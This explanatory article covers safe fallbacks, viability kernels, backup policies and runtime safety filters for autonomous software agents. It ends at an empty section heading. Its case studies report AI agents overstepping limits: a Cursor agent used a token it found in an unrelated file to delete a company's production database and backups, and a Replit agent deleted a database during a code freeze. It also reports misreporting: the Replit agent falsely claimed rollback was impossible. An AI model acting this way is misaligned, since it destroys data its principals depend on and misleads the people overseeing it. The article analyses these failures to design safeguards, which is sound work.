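# Keeping a known-safe fallback available when autonomous software agents act

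## Safe states, backup policies and undo in software

A fallback is a tested procedure that returns a system to a known-good condition and keeps it there, plus whatever the procedure needs to run, such as a backup copy, valid credentials and enough time. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, defines exactly when a system can still return to safety. The people who run databases and online services have practical tools for returning it, such as backups, logs and ways to undo a release. Both are relevant to software agents, which now edit code, run commands and change live systems with little supervision, and which can destroy a backup as easily as they can damage the data it protects.

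### What an agent can change

An agent here means a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. A tool may be a shell (a text interface for giving commands to an operating system), a database connection, or a cloud provider's interface for creating and deleting servers. The model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands, runs them, returns the results and enforces limits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent and also makes it responsible for scheduling checks and recovery.

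The state closest to the model is its context, the running record of instructions, tool results and notes that it reads at each step. Next come the files and running processes on the machine where the agent works, then the databases and cloud resources it can reach, and then systems that belong to other people, such as a customer's mailbox or a bank. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the context from everything else. A harness can always roll back the context by cutting it off at an earlier point, but it can roll back changes to the outside world only if the actions that made them allow it. *Planarian* (2026) lists deleted files, wrong packages and bad database writes as typical damage, and requires recovery to keep local state, remote state and the agent's context consistent with one another. If recovery restored only the files to an hour-old version, the agent would still act on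 what it read ten minutes ago.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that failed a task in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, had an effect outside the agent. Resetting the agent's memory to any earlier point would have left both effects in place.

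The same researchers had Anthropic's language model Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to estimate how often such a reset would be enough. According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 runs, so these proportions are rough.

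Recovery matters in long tasks because small error rates compound. If a task needs N steps and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole run is right with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, that falls below one half at 69 steps. Wang and colleagues model recovery with made-up but plausible numbers. A clean run goes wrong with probability 0.03 at each step. Once wrong, it becomes an irreversible failure with probability 0.05 at each step and recovers with probability r. Over 100 steps, about one run in ten avoids irreversible failure if r is zero, compared with about six in ten if r is 0.25. The model assumes that a run that has gone wrong always has a way to recover, but an agent's own actions can remove it.

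### The safe set and the viability kernel

The safe set contains the states that are acceptable now, whatever may follow from them. This is a weak condition because, as Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) note in *Viability of Future Actions*, some states that are not failures themselves still lead inevitably to failure. For example, a car travelling at full speed a few metres from a wall is in the safe set because it has not hit anything yet, even though it can no longer stop in time.

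The viability kernel excludes those states, since it contains only states from which some choice of actions keeps the system in the safe set forever. Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the concept in 1985, according to *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995). *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) illustrates it with two starting points, x₀ and x₁, both inside the permitted region. Every path from x₀ breaks the constraints in finite time, while from x₁ one path stays inside forever and another does not. Only x₁ is in the kernel, but an agent starting there can still leave the permitted region by taking the wrong path. The book distinguishes kernel membership from the much stricter condition that every path from a state stays inside.

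Where the number of states is finite, a short procedure finds the kernel. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, states it compactly. Write Post(s, a) for the set of all states that action a might produce from state s. For any candidate set K, define

V(K) = the safe states s in K that have at least one available action a with Post(s, a) wholly inside K.

The procedure starts with K equal to the safe set and applies V repeatedly, which can only remove states. When a pass removes nothing, K is the greatest fixed point of V, the largest set that V leaves unchanged, and this set is the viability kernel. Every earlier pass removes at least one state, so the procedure stops within as many passes as there are states. One suitable action is enough to keep a state in K, because the agent can choose it, but every possible outcome of that action must lie in K, including unlikely ones.

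Physical systems have infinitely many states, so the procedure needs a grid to handle them. Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990), in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, gave an early algorithm, and Patrick Saint-Pierre developed one that works on a regular grid of points. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) points out that Saint-Pierre's method approaches the kernel from the outside, so the computed set generally includes some points that do not belong, though fewer as the grid gets finer. This is a safety problem because those points are wrongly treated as recoverable. Large state spaces are also difficult to handle, and in 1995 Aubin and Frankowska reported programs that ran on personal computers "for small dimensions". A company's cloud account has more possible states than anyone could list, so for software agents the kernel is mainly a definition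 to reason with.

### A database with five states

As a small example of the whole calculation, suppose an agent works on a company database. The company keeps a backup copy and a log of every change. An engineer could in principle reconstruct the data from the log. The table gives each state a short name and lists every state that each available action might lead to.

| State | Acceptable now? | Available actions and possible results |
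|---|---|---|
| Healthy: good data with a backup | Yes | Work → healthy or restorable; restore → healthy |
| Restorable: damaged data with a backup | Yes | Work → restorable; restore → healthy; delete the backup → log-only |
| Log-only: damaged data with only a change log | Yes | Work → log-only; rebuild from the log → healthy; clear the log → exposed |
| Exposed: damaged data with neither, not yet noticed | Yes | Work → exposed or failed |
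| Failed: data needed and missing | No | None |

Working on healthy data can damage it. While a backup or a log exists, a request for the damaged data can wait until somebody restores or rebuilds it, so continuing to work is not yet a failure. Rebuilding from the log includes making a fresh backup. In the exposed state there is no backup or log, and the next request for the data ends in failure.

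The calculation starts with the four acceptable states. The first pass removes the exposed state, because its only action, work, might lead to failure. Healthy and restorable stay because restoring from either leads to healthy, and log-only stays because rebuilding leads to healthy. The second pass removes nothing, so the viability kernel consists of healthy, restorable and log-only.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) applies the same procedure to pairs of a state and an action, which also shows which actions an agent may still take. Seven of the example's nine pairs survive. Working in the exposed state is removed first, because it can lead straight to failure. The exposed state then has no action left, so it is removed, and clearing the log is removed as a result. Clearing a log is routine housekeeping that frees disk space, causes no error message and does no further damage to the database.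 Yet once the log is cleared, nobody can prevent the failure, which may come weeks later. The stricter set, from which every path stays safe, is empty here because even from the healthy state an agent can damage the data, delete the backup, clear the log and carry on working.

Agents' errors often go undiscovered for a long time. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median distance from the original fault to the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Most of those faults were wrong decisions or invented facts, not damaged databases, but in either case the agent keeps acting before the fault is discovered and may use up its options for returning to a safe state.

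Delay also causes trouble for any safety test that covers only a limited number of steps. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) deal with systems subject to unbounded random disturbances, for which no guarantee can hold for all time. They therefore define a state as viable if some policy keeps the system safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. If each step of work brings a 1% chance that someone needs the data, the exposed state has about a 90% chance of getting through ten steps, so it passes with T = 10 and δ = 0.1. Over 100 steps the chance is 37%, and it fails. A test that covers less time than people usually take to notice damage will pass states that are already lost.

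### A possible retreat and a tested one

If a state is in the viability kernel, some way back exists, but this does not mean that anyone on duty knows it or could follow it. A backup policy is a fixed, tested procedure that returns the system to a known-good state and keeps it there. The states from which a particular backup policy is known to succeed form its recoverable set. This set lies inside the viability kernel because following the policy from any of those states keeps the system safe.

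In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) builds backup policies for robots from a recovery policy, which drives the robot towards a safe resting point, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. For a robot that runs on legs, the recovery policy brings it to a halt and the equilibrium policy keeps it standing. Bastani calls a state recoverable if the backup policy, started from that state, reaches a resting point within N steps and passes only through safe states on the way. Simulating the policy forward from the robot's current state checks this and takes far less computation than working out the whole kernel. If the simulation doesn't finish in time, the state counts as not recoverable.

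Software teams can easily neglect to keep a system in a safe state after restoring it. If an engineer restores a database that an agent damaged through a faulty plan, and the agent is still running that plan, it could damage the database again. A complete backup policy would also stop the agent or withdraw its write access.

Whether a backup policy works depends on the state it starts from. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of braking, which avoids a collision only if enough distance remains. When chance affects the outcome, the claim that a backup policy works has to be probabilistic. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, calls a state ε-recoverable if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system gets back within N steps without leaving the safe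 set. Similarly, a team that has restored its database in 19 of 20 drills has grounds for a probabilistic claim about its backups, but cannot be certain that a restore will work.

Suppose the company in the example has tested one backup policy, which is to restore the latest backup. This policy succeeds from the healthy and restorable states but fails from the log-only state, where there is no backup to restore. The recoverable set therefore contains two states, while the kernel contains three. An agent that deletes the backup while the data are damaged leaves the recoverable set but stays in the kernel, because recovery through the log is still possible, although nobody has tried it.

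How much that matters depends on how far one trusts the table, where rebuilding from the log leads to healthy data by assumption. In a real company, the log might have a gap, or the rebuild script might date from an older version of the database. In either case, the table was wrong and log-only was never in the kernel. A successful trial of the rebuild would add log-only to the recoverable set without changing the database. Test results can also become outdated, since a restore that worked in March may fail in June because a password has expired.

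Keeping an agent inside the recoverable set rules out some harmless actions, such as deleting the backup of a damaged database when the log would have been enough to restore it. Bastani gives the extreme case of a backup policy defined only at the resting points. A robot restricted to states covered by that policy would never move. A better backup policy restricts the agent less. Control engineers enforce the restriction with safety filters that allow an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards.

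### Undo in software

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, and a rollback returns the system to that state. Snapshots differ in what they cover. General tools such as CRIU restore the state of running processes. DeltaBox, which is designed for the sandboxes (isolated environments) where agents run, extends such tools to roll back files as well. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its environment and keeps a memory of failed attempts, so that the agent does not unknowingly repeat a failed plan.

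A restore is measured by its recovery point, which is how much recent work it loses, and its recovery time, which is how long it takes. If a company backs up its database at two in the morning, an agent damages the data at five in the afternoon and the restore takes four hours, the company loses fifteen hours of changes and waits four hours for the rest. The five-state example left out both measures and assumed that a request for the data could wait. If customers can wait only one hour and the restore takes four, continuing to work in the restorable state can lead to failure, and the table would have to show this.

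An external effect is a consequence outside the state that a snapshot covers, such as a sent email or a bank transfer. Rolling back the agent's machine does not recall the email. It may be possible to compensate for an action that cannot be reversed by taking a new action that offsets it, such as refunding a mistaken charge or apologizing for a mistaken message. *Revisable by Design* calls an action compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state, and irreversible if no such action exists or it would take prohibitive effort or expense. Whether an action is compensable therefore depends partly on who judges what is acceptable. A shop may consider a refund enough when a customer who missed a rent payment while waiting for it does not.

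*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep memories between tasks, distinguishes between rolling back internal state, half-finished workflows and external effects. It found that rollback of any kind was rare, and rollback of external effects rarer still. Part of the reason is that most of the systems surveyed did not log which actions followed from which stored fact, so when a fact later proved false, nobody could list what to repair.

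A staged commit puts the irreversible step last. An engineer or a harness prepares or releases a change in steps and checks each one before starting the next. For example, an email can sit in an outbox for review before it is sent. An engineer can hide a database table from users for a week before erasing it, and make it visible again if something breaks in that time.

Three questions apply to any agent that can change a live system, and to any incident in which one has gone wrong: what the fallback was, whether anyone knew from a trial under similar conditions that it worked, and what could remove it. For the damaged database that still has its backup, the fallback is a restore, and the drills are the evidence that it works. The agent can remove that fallback if its credentials allow it to delete the backup.

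## Safety filters in control that keep a backup manoeuvre ready

Control engineers put safety filters on robots, vehicles and aircraft whose main controller they cannot fully verify, because it is a neural network, a complicated planner or a human pilot. The filter checks each action before the machine carries it out, and replaces any that would leave the machine without a tested way back to safety. In a tutorial on such filters, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the check does not depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can therefore change the controller without verifying the filter again. The same independence would be useful for a language model, whose commands nobody can verify in advance.

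### The filter rule

A filter needs a model f that predicts the next state f(x, u) from the current state x and an action u. It also needs the safe set, a backup policy, and a resting set, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves while it follows the backup policy. For a car, the resting set might be every state in which it is stopped clear of traffic. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circle that it can keep flying.

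At every decision step the filter goes through the same routine:

1. Read the current state x and the proposed action u.
2. Predict the state x′ = f(x, u) that the action would produce.
3. Simulate the backup policy from x′ for up to N steps.
4. If the simulated run stays in the safe set and reaches the resting set, carry out u.
5. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action for x.

The main controller can take over again as soon as one of its proposals passes the safety check. In Bastani's example of a running robot, the recovery policy may slow the robot for a few steps and then return control without stopping it. Other designs keep the backup in charge until a release condition is met, which prevents the backup manoeuvre from being interrupted partway.

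### Why a safe start stays safe

The simulation covers only N steps, but the guarantee covers all later time. The proof is by induction and uses the recoverable set, which contains every state that would pass the simulation in steps 3 and 4. Suppose the current state x is recoverable. If the filter accepts u, the next state x′ has just passed that simulation, so it is recoverable. If the filter refuses u, the machine takes the first step of the backup run from x. That run was safe and ended in the resting set. The run from the new state is the same run without its first state, and if it needs an extra step at the end, that step stays in the resting set. The next state is therefore recoverable in both cases. Every recoverable state is safe, so a machine that starts in one stays safe.

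This argument does not depend on the quality of the proposed actions. Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole while moving to the right. He trained the main controller on runs of 200 steps, then used it for runs of 1,000 steps. All the states it visited were safe with the filter, compared with almost none without it.

The argument depends on the model. Bastani assumes known, deterministic dynamics, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. A common remedy is to simulate a band of possible runs and require all of them to be safe. Goodall does this with a model learned from data, using bands meant to contain the true state with 99.99% confidence. The extra computation takes up most of the training time if the filter runs at every step.

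The filter also has to observe the state correctly. In *gatekeeper*, Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) allow for a vehicle that can observe only part of its surroundings, but they assume that its estimate of the safe region never includes an unsafe place. They also assume that later measurements never reclassify a safe place as unsafe, so a plan that passed an earlier check remains valid.

Finally, the backup has to work. One way to ensure this is to verify the backup controller in advance, but *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, an unverified controller may propose retreats as long as the filter checks each one and stores the last that passed. If the controller later fails to find a new retreat, the machine follows the stored one. The check and the stored plan therefore have to be reliable.

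### Stopping in front of a wall

In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), a state is recoverable if the robot can safely brake to a stop. For example, a vehicle that drives straight towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 0.5 m/s² has a braking distance of v²/(2a) = 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 m. If the filter decides every 0.1 s, the vehicle travels another 0.2 m at constant speed before the next decision, so the filter lets it continue at that speed only if at least 4.2 m are free.

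At 4.1 m from the wall the vehicle can still stop, but after one more step at constant speed it would have 3.9 m left and could not, so the filter has to brake now. Accelerating at 0.5 m/s² for one step would require about 4.4 m, more than constant speed does, because the vehicle would then be going faster when it started to brake. A filter that checks less often has to intervene earlier. If it decided only once a second, the vehicle would need 6 m even at constant speed.

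Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 0.4 m/s², so stopping takes 5 m. A filter that still assumes 0.5 m/s² would allow another step at 4.2 m from the wall, brake at 4 m, and let the vehicle hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s. An engineer could design for the wet floor and always require 5.2 m of free space, but on a dry floor the filter would stop the vehicle unnecessarily at distances from 4.2 to 5.2 m.

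### When to switch to the backup

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that rely on a backup policy. It examines the set of states in which each filter leaves the main controller's action unchanged. A filter with a larger set interferes less.

Bastani's model predictive shielding is the rule described above. It tests a single plan that follows the main controller for one decision step and then switches to the backup.

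A backup control barrier function adjusts the action instead of accepting or refusing it. The filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and records the smallest safety margin h along that run, including the margin by which the run ends inside the resting set. Where h is zero or more, the backup works. The filter then picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

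where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger the margin may shrink quickly, but as h approaches zero it has to shrink more and more slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A vehicle nearing the wall would ease off gradually. In practice the filter enforces a version of this condition at a finite number of points along the simulated run.

Gatekeeper, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, looks for the longest time T that the main controller can run before the backup takes over. It tries values of T from a maximum T_H down to zero and stores the first plan that passes the safety check. If no new plan passes at the next update, the vehicle continues with the stored plan, which ends in the backup. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on a simulated helicopter that follows the edge of a spreading wildfire. The backup flies the helicopter straight away from the fire, faster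 than the fire can spread. The helicopter was meant to fly at 15 m/s, 100 m from the fire. Without a filter, it entered the fire three times. An older filter that mixes the backup into every command kept it safe, but it averaged 240 m from the fire and 10 m/s. With gatekeeper, it stayed out of the fire and averaged 108 m and 14.9 m/s.

Gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, provided both use the same model and backup and T_H is at least one decision step long. Shielding accepts a state when the plan with T equal to one decision step passes. Gatekeeper also checks that plan, so it too finds a plan that passes. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for the barrier method, except at the edge of the set of states where that method leaves the action unchanged.

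Gatekeeper accepts many states that shielding and the barrier method refuse, because a backup manoeuvre that is unsafe now may be safe later. Kim and colleagues show this with a double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration the controller sets directly. It moves in a plane at 2 m/s, can accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² in each direction, and has to avoid a disc at the origin. The main controller follows the line y = 2, above the disc, while the backup heads for the line y = −2, below it. The vehicle could hit the disc if it turned for the lower line too early, but it could turn safely after passing the disc.

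Kim and colleagues also simulated two traffic problems. In one, a robot has to get down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's only refuge is a pocket in the side wall. In the other, a car drives in motorway traffic, and its backup is to change to an empty lane.

| Filter | Main controller's action kept, hallway | Reached the end of the hallway | Main controller's action kept, motorway |
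|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With shielding or the barrier method, the robot went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never got through. These figures are averages over five runs. Dimitra Panagou co-wrote both the comparison and the gatekeeper paper. The inclusion result is proved mathematically, so it does not depend on these figures. Gatekeeper's practical advantage varies with the settings, because with a short T_H it behaves almost like shielding.

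Gatekeeper has a drawback that the table leaves out. It must predict what the main controller will do for up to T_H, which was ten seconds in the hallway, whereas shielding needs only the next action. An immediate retreat may also be impossible while gatekeeper's plan is under way. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes another way to reduce interference. When the filter rejects an action, a planner looks for a detour that still makes progress on the task and passes only through recoverable states.

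### Harmless actions that filters refuse

An over-cautious filter can become a safety problem if people switch it off. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system called Auto GCAS, which predicts whether the aircraft could still pull up before hitting the ground. Just before it would be too late, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. The aircraft had dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

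The designers therefore had to find out how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. They did not count an intervention within that limit as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

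In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how many harmless actions a filter refuses when it has to work from camera images. A simulated ball rolls through a U-shaped maze containing a randomly placed block. Each action is a series of five pushes, and the backup is to brake. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards. A neural network compresses the images into a description that the filter uses, and the researchers compared three ways of training that network.

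They first measured how much caution a description makes unavoidable. They grouped recorded actions with similar descriptions and similar pushes, then calculated the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose group contains at least one hazard. If a filter makes one decision per group and must refuse every recorded hazard, it must also refuse all the safe actions grouped with a hazard, so the overlap is the lowest rate at which it can refuse safe actions. The overlap was 96–97% for a network trained only to predict what happens next, 94–96% when the same network also learned to predict hazards, and 44–46% for a separate network trained on hazards alone. These figures change with group size, but the separate network had the lowest overlap at every size tried.

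Working filters can make finer distinctions than a single decision per group allows. Mootz and colleagues trained one filter for each description and set its threshold to accept about 2% of hazards. The three filters then refused 30%, 32% and 16% of safe actions, respectively. With a stricter target of accepting 0.2% of hazards, they refused more safe actions, from 28% for the best filter to 67% for the worst.

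Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, but nearly half of all runs ended in a collision. With the filter built on the separate network, it still reached 72%, and collisions fell to about 7%. The other two filters also prevented most collisions, but their refusals reduced the share of goals reached to 39% and 32%. These results come from one simulated maze, so they are weak evidence about other machines.

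A more general problem is that a low average error rate can hide a kind of danger that the filter's inputs leave out. In 600 pairs of scenes, only the position of the block differed, so the same pushes were safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The network trained only on prediction had dropped the block from its description, and its filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. This filter still met its overall target, accepting 1.8% of all hazards, but it accepted 15% of those that the block caused.

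### Simplex, a filter for software upgrades

Safety filters grew partly out of software maintenance. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is about industrial systems that must stay dependable while engineers change them. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes how to install a new controller while the plant keeps running. The demonstration used a semiconductor manufacturing process, where stopping to test each upgrade would be expensive.

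A typical Simplex system runs the new, unverified controller beside a simple, verified one. A monitor watches the plant, and a switch gives control to the simple controller when the plant nears the edge of the region where that controller can keep it safe. Crenshaw (2008) describes the combination as having the safety of the simple controller and the features of the new one. In some versions engineers work out the region beforehand, and in others the monitor simulates the backup at each step, as in the filter rule above.

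The idea is easiest to apply to a program that only computes. A fast, untested routine might sort a list, and a short check then confirms that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow, proven routine sorts the original list instead. The program doesn't need to predict whether the fast routine will fail, because a bad result does no harm until it is used and the original list is still there. Some actions of an agent with a shell are like this, such as editing a file in a private copy of a project. Many others are closer to the vehicle approaching the wall, because they can do harm before anything checks the result.

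### Applying the filter rule to software agents

Recovery time and recovery point correspond fairly exactly to braking distance. Suppose a shop can tolerate an hour without its database and the loss of an hour of orders. A restore takes 40 minutes. An agent works in ten-minute batches, and a check after each batch detects any damage. In the worst case, the first command of a batch breaks the database and the outage lasts 10 + 40 = 50 minutes, so the harness can allow the batch. If the database grows until a restore takes 55 minutes, the same batch could cause a 65-minute outage, and the harness should refuse it. The ten minutes correspond to the 0.2 m that the vehicle covers before its next decision.

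The recovery point sets a separate limit on how much data a restore may lose. If the latest backup is 55 minutes old when the batch starts, a restore at the end of the batch loses 65 minutes of orders, which exceeds that limit. The harness can cut the loss to ten minutes by taking a fresh snapshot before the batch, whereas a driver can shorten the braking distance only by slowing down. This assumes that the check finds the damage straight away. If the check takes three batches to find it, the newest snapshots contain the damage too, and the team needs an older one.

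Software also offers an exact copy of the system, which control engineers rarely have. A harness can run a proposed command on a copy of the database, then run the restore on that copy and test the result. This trial replaces steps 2 and 3 of the filter rule and requires no model of whatever the copy includes. But copies leave out things such as live customer traffic, outside services and the load on the real machines. They can also contain things they shouldn't, such as working credentials for the mail server, which would let the trial send real emails.

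Where no faithful copy exists, the filter has to predict what a command will do, and here the analogy is weakest. Agrawal and colleagues could assume a maximum wind gust and a maximum rate of fire spread, and a margin based on those limits covers every smaller error. Shell commands have no comparable limit, since a stray space in a delete command can extend it from one folder to a whole disk. A command's effect also depends on where it runs, just as the safety of a push depended on the position of the block. The same text may clear a test database or the live one, and a filter that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases, so it would have to refuse both or accept both.

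For the same reason, gatekeeper's longer plans are hard to use with a language model. The harness receives the next command but cannot reliably predict later ones, so it is closer to model predictive shielding and must ensure that a retreat exists after every command. That would rule out some useful work, such as moving a database in several steps when the system cannot run with the move half done. The harness could treat the whole move as one action and test it on a copy first. STRATUS, an agent that repairs cloud services, relies on undoing repairs that fail.

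The proof for gatekeeper holds only if a place that was safe at the last check remains safe. In a company, other people write to the same systems, so a colleague may change a password or a scheduled job may delete old backups between the check and the command. The harness can lock the database or repeat the check immediately before acting, but a lock helps only if everybody's tools respect it.

Falling back can also harm other people. Restoring a database from a backup may erase an hour of orders that customers placed after the backup, including orders the agent's mistake never affected. Auto GCAS has rules for a similar problem, since a sudden pull-up could be dangerous. For example, it does not activate during aerial refuelling or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A software backup policy needs similar rules, such as a requirement to save recent orders separately before overwriting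 the database.

Finding a resting set is harder too, because a stopped payment service is already failing its customers, whereas a parked car can stay parked. Switching a database to read-only is more like an aircraft circling. It prevents new damage and gives engineers time, but only until the business needs to record something. The harness would have to include that waiting time in the state, as Hobbs and colleagues do with fuel in their spacecraft example.

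The filter's description of the state also has to include the fallback. In the five-state database example, a filter would block the agent from deleting the backup while the data are damaged, because the simulated restore would fail. But if the description covered only the data, deleting the backup would appear to change nothing, and the filter would allow it. This mistake is less likely in a car, where a steering command does not normally remove the brakes, than with an agent, whose ordinary tools may let one command remove the fallback or even edit the harness that runs the filter.

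## The PocketOS deletion and backups that an agent can reach

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, and the same command deleted the backups. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. News reports differ on some details, but these two accounts agree on the command and most of what led up to it.

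### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database's files. This required a token, a long password that lets a program give Railway commands, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his services, and did not know it could also delete volumes.

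The agent then sent Railway a single delete request, which took nine seconds by Crane's account. Railway's API did not require confirmation. The volume held the production database, and according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes its backups. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though such a wrong guess would be consistent with the task it was doing.

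Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Stripe, the payment company, kept billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

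Railway later recovered all the data, and both companies confirmed this, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not customers set up their own, but he does not specify which copies Railway restored the data from. He adds that the delete request made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, so some of them may have survived. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, attribute the recovery to Railway's own backups.

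### Leaving the recoverable set

PocketOS's fallback was to restore a recent backup from the volume. Crane doesn't mention anyone testing this. If it would have worked, the system was still in the recoverable set when the agent found the token, because finding it changed neither the data nor the backups. The delete request removed both at once, which took the system out of the set. The three-month-old copy was a fallback only for a business that could tolerate losing three months of bookings.

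If a weekend of disruption is acceptable, the system was still in the viability kernel, since Railway could restore the data. But PocketOS could not have relied on this. Another customer had lost a volume to the same kind of request on 13 April and asked, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, whether Railway had any snapshot or backup of its own. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. PocketOS was therefore in much the same position as the log-only database in the five-state example, where a means of recovery existed but nobody had shown that it worked.

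Several changes could have prevented the loss:

| Change | Effect on the agent's request | Data PocketOS would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Token that can only manage web addresses | Railway refuses it | None |
| Approval by a person, outside the agent's session | Nothing happens until someone approves | None, unless the person approves by mistake |
| Backups in a separate account | The live database disappears | Changes since the latest backup |
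| 48-hour delay before deletion | Railway schedules the deletion | None, if someone cancels in time |

The 48-hour delay is the best single change for this incident. Railway already applied it to deletions made from its dashboard, but a program could delete data immediately and irreversibly. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could have cancelled it if the delay had applied. The delay would also have worked regardless of which token the agent found.

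It is less certain that a narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab says that narrower types existed, but that the process for creating tokens made the broadest one the easiest to choose. The narrower tokens he lists limit access to one workspace or project, so a token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the site's volume. Railway has since extended the delay to API deletions and to the backups.

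A safety filter would also have refused the request if its description of the system had included the backups. Railway, as the host, knew where the backups were, which is a reason for the host to run the check. Crane reaches a similar conclusion because written instructions didn't stop the agent. His project's rules and Cursor's own prompt both included warnings against destructive actions.

### A false report at Replit

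In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells an online programming environment. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything, but it deleted the production database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had in fact worked.

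The fallback was Replit's built-in rollback, which the agent had not removed, so the database was still recoverable when its owner was told it was lost. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already said the rollback covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. If the owner had believed the data was lost and started again from nothing, he would have thrown away good data. If a deletion can be undone only within 48 hours, an owner who believes a false report of this kind could lose the data permanently by not trying to restore it in time.

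The deletion happened because Replit was then using one database for previews, tests and the live application, a setup described in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether this setup could cause such a deletion. In their offline copy of the situation, the user asks an agent to repair a search function during a code freeze. A project file states that tests and production share a database, and the test setup recreates a table in it. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 production records. Agents built on current models did so in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database, no agent wiped any records.

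This shows that a shared database is enough to cause such a deletion, although nobody can confirm without Replit's logs that a test run caused the original one. Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. An agent working on the application no longer changes the live data directly, so the owner is less likely to need to roll that data back.

### A failed backup in Sweden

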